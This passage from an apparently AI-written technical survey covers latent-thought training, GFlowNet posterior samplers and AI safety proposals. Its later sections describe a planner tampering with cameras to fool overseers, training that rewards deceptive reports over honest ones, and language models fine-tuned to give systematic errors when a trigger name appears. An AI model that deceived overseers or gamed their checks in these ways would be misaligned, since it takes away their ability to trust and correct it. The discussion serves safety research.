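*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to web pages. The observation y is now a passage of text, and z is a written guess at the background knowledge and reasoning behind it. A single language model learns p(z, y) from training examples that place z before the passage and q(z|y) from examples that place z after it, with the order chosen at random.

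An existing model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the first thoughts. In later rounds, the new model writes four candidate thoughts for each passage and keeps one, chosen with probability proportional to its importance weight. The next model trains on the resulting pairs of passages and thoughts.

Because both directions learn from the same pairs, q can agree with the model's posterior even if the thoughts have nothing to do with what the writers were thinking. If the thoughts were random text, unrelated to the passages, a perfect fit in both directions would still make the bound tight. The ELBO's improvement from round to round is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of better thoughts. It is more convincing that the likelihood of the raw text improved similarly and that accuracy on MATH rose over three rounds. Each round restarted from the same base model and used the same passages, so better thoughts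 are the likely cause.

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its thoughts. With thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, a model of 1.1 billion parameters scored 25.4% on MATH and 33.6% on GSM8K. When they blocked the special format for thoughts and put the worked examples in ordinary text, the scores fell to 20.3% and 23.0%. The model benefits from the format, but it could still reason in ordinary text, so the test does not isolate the effect of the thoughts' content. It also does not measure whether the thoughts are correct.

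None of these studies directly measured how far a language model's posterior had shifted to suit its sampler. Doing so would require adapting the exchange experiment by Cremer and colleagues, with the same language model trained under two different samplers. Independent grading of the reasoning steps would then show whether the shift had made them worse.

### Sampling from a fixed model's posterior

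Such an experiment would need a good sampler for the posterior of a frozen language model. Hu, Jain and colleagues train one in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023). They leave the original model unchanged and fine-tune a copy to write each text z with probability proportional to p(z, y|x), which is the posterior up to a constant. Their method, a generative flow network (GFlowNet), trains the copy to match this whole distribution and not just to find the most probable texts. In a simple test, they asked a model for random whole numbers up to 100, where the target is a uniform distribution. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence from that target from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

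Since the original model does not change, its posterior doesn't either, so the sampler can match it more closely only through better inference. But the sampler inherits the model's errors. Suppose the model writes a flawed argument 80% of the time and then gives the correct answer in half of those cases. The other 20% of the time, it writes a sound argument and then answers correctly in 90% of cases. By Bayes' rule, a perfect posterior sampler, given the correct answer, writes the flawed argument 69% of the time.

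The answers can improve even though the original model stays the same, because on new questions the sampler generates the reasoning and the original model only adds the answer. With 10 labeled examples, this approach beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at judging whether a sentence is subjective. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues also updated the language model on the sampled reasoning, an EM step that lets the posterior change again.

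*GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) trains the sampler and the generative model together from the start. The method was tested on learning grammars and on image VAEs with discrete latent variables. A GFlowNet can represent dependence between latent variables, so it could match the posterior of the XOR decoder. But during joint training, the sampler can still lag behind the changing posterior, as He and colleagues' encoders did.

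### Explanations in two safety proposals

Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of both GFlowNet papers, and his colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would infer latent explanations of data instead of acting in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that Scientist AI would be designed to have no goals and few means to act. The paper concedes that agentic behavior could still arise in subtle ways. It also claims that the system's predictions would be as explainable as possible, because users could keep asking for the reasons behind each answer.

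A system without goals could still give inaccurate explanations, because the ordinary gradient of the bound moves its reasoning prior toward the sampler. Repeated questioning is a more relevant safeguard. It should expose the argument that gets from 105 to 195, since no step connects the two numbers. It is less useful against an explanation that is consistent but wrong, such as the rotated latents in the sheared example, which predict every observation correctly. Reporting several explanations with their probabilities would be more honest, but if they fit the data equally well, their relative odds remain the same as in the prior.

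Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planner uses it to choose actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage does not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that makes the system report such knowledge honestly, and they describe the problem as open.

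The latents here may be correct even when the report is wrong, which is a different problem from a VAE having the wrong latents. Suppose trainers reward reports that match what people conclude from the footage. An honest system, which reports what the prediction model represents, earns the same reward as a system that reports what people would conclude, except when the footage fools people. In those cases the honest system earns less. Neither a tighter bound nor a more accurate prediction of the footage would correct this.

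Christiano has also argued that a limited solution would be valuable. His talk abstract, posted by Gerlach in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. He expects that eliciting knowledge like this, where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it, would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

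*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies language models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear classifiers applied to the models' internal activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was false. The researchers could check every answer because they had planted the errors themselves. In the camera example, nobody has correct labels for the cases in which everyone wrongly believes the footage.
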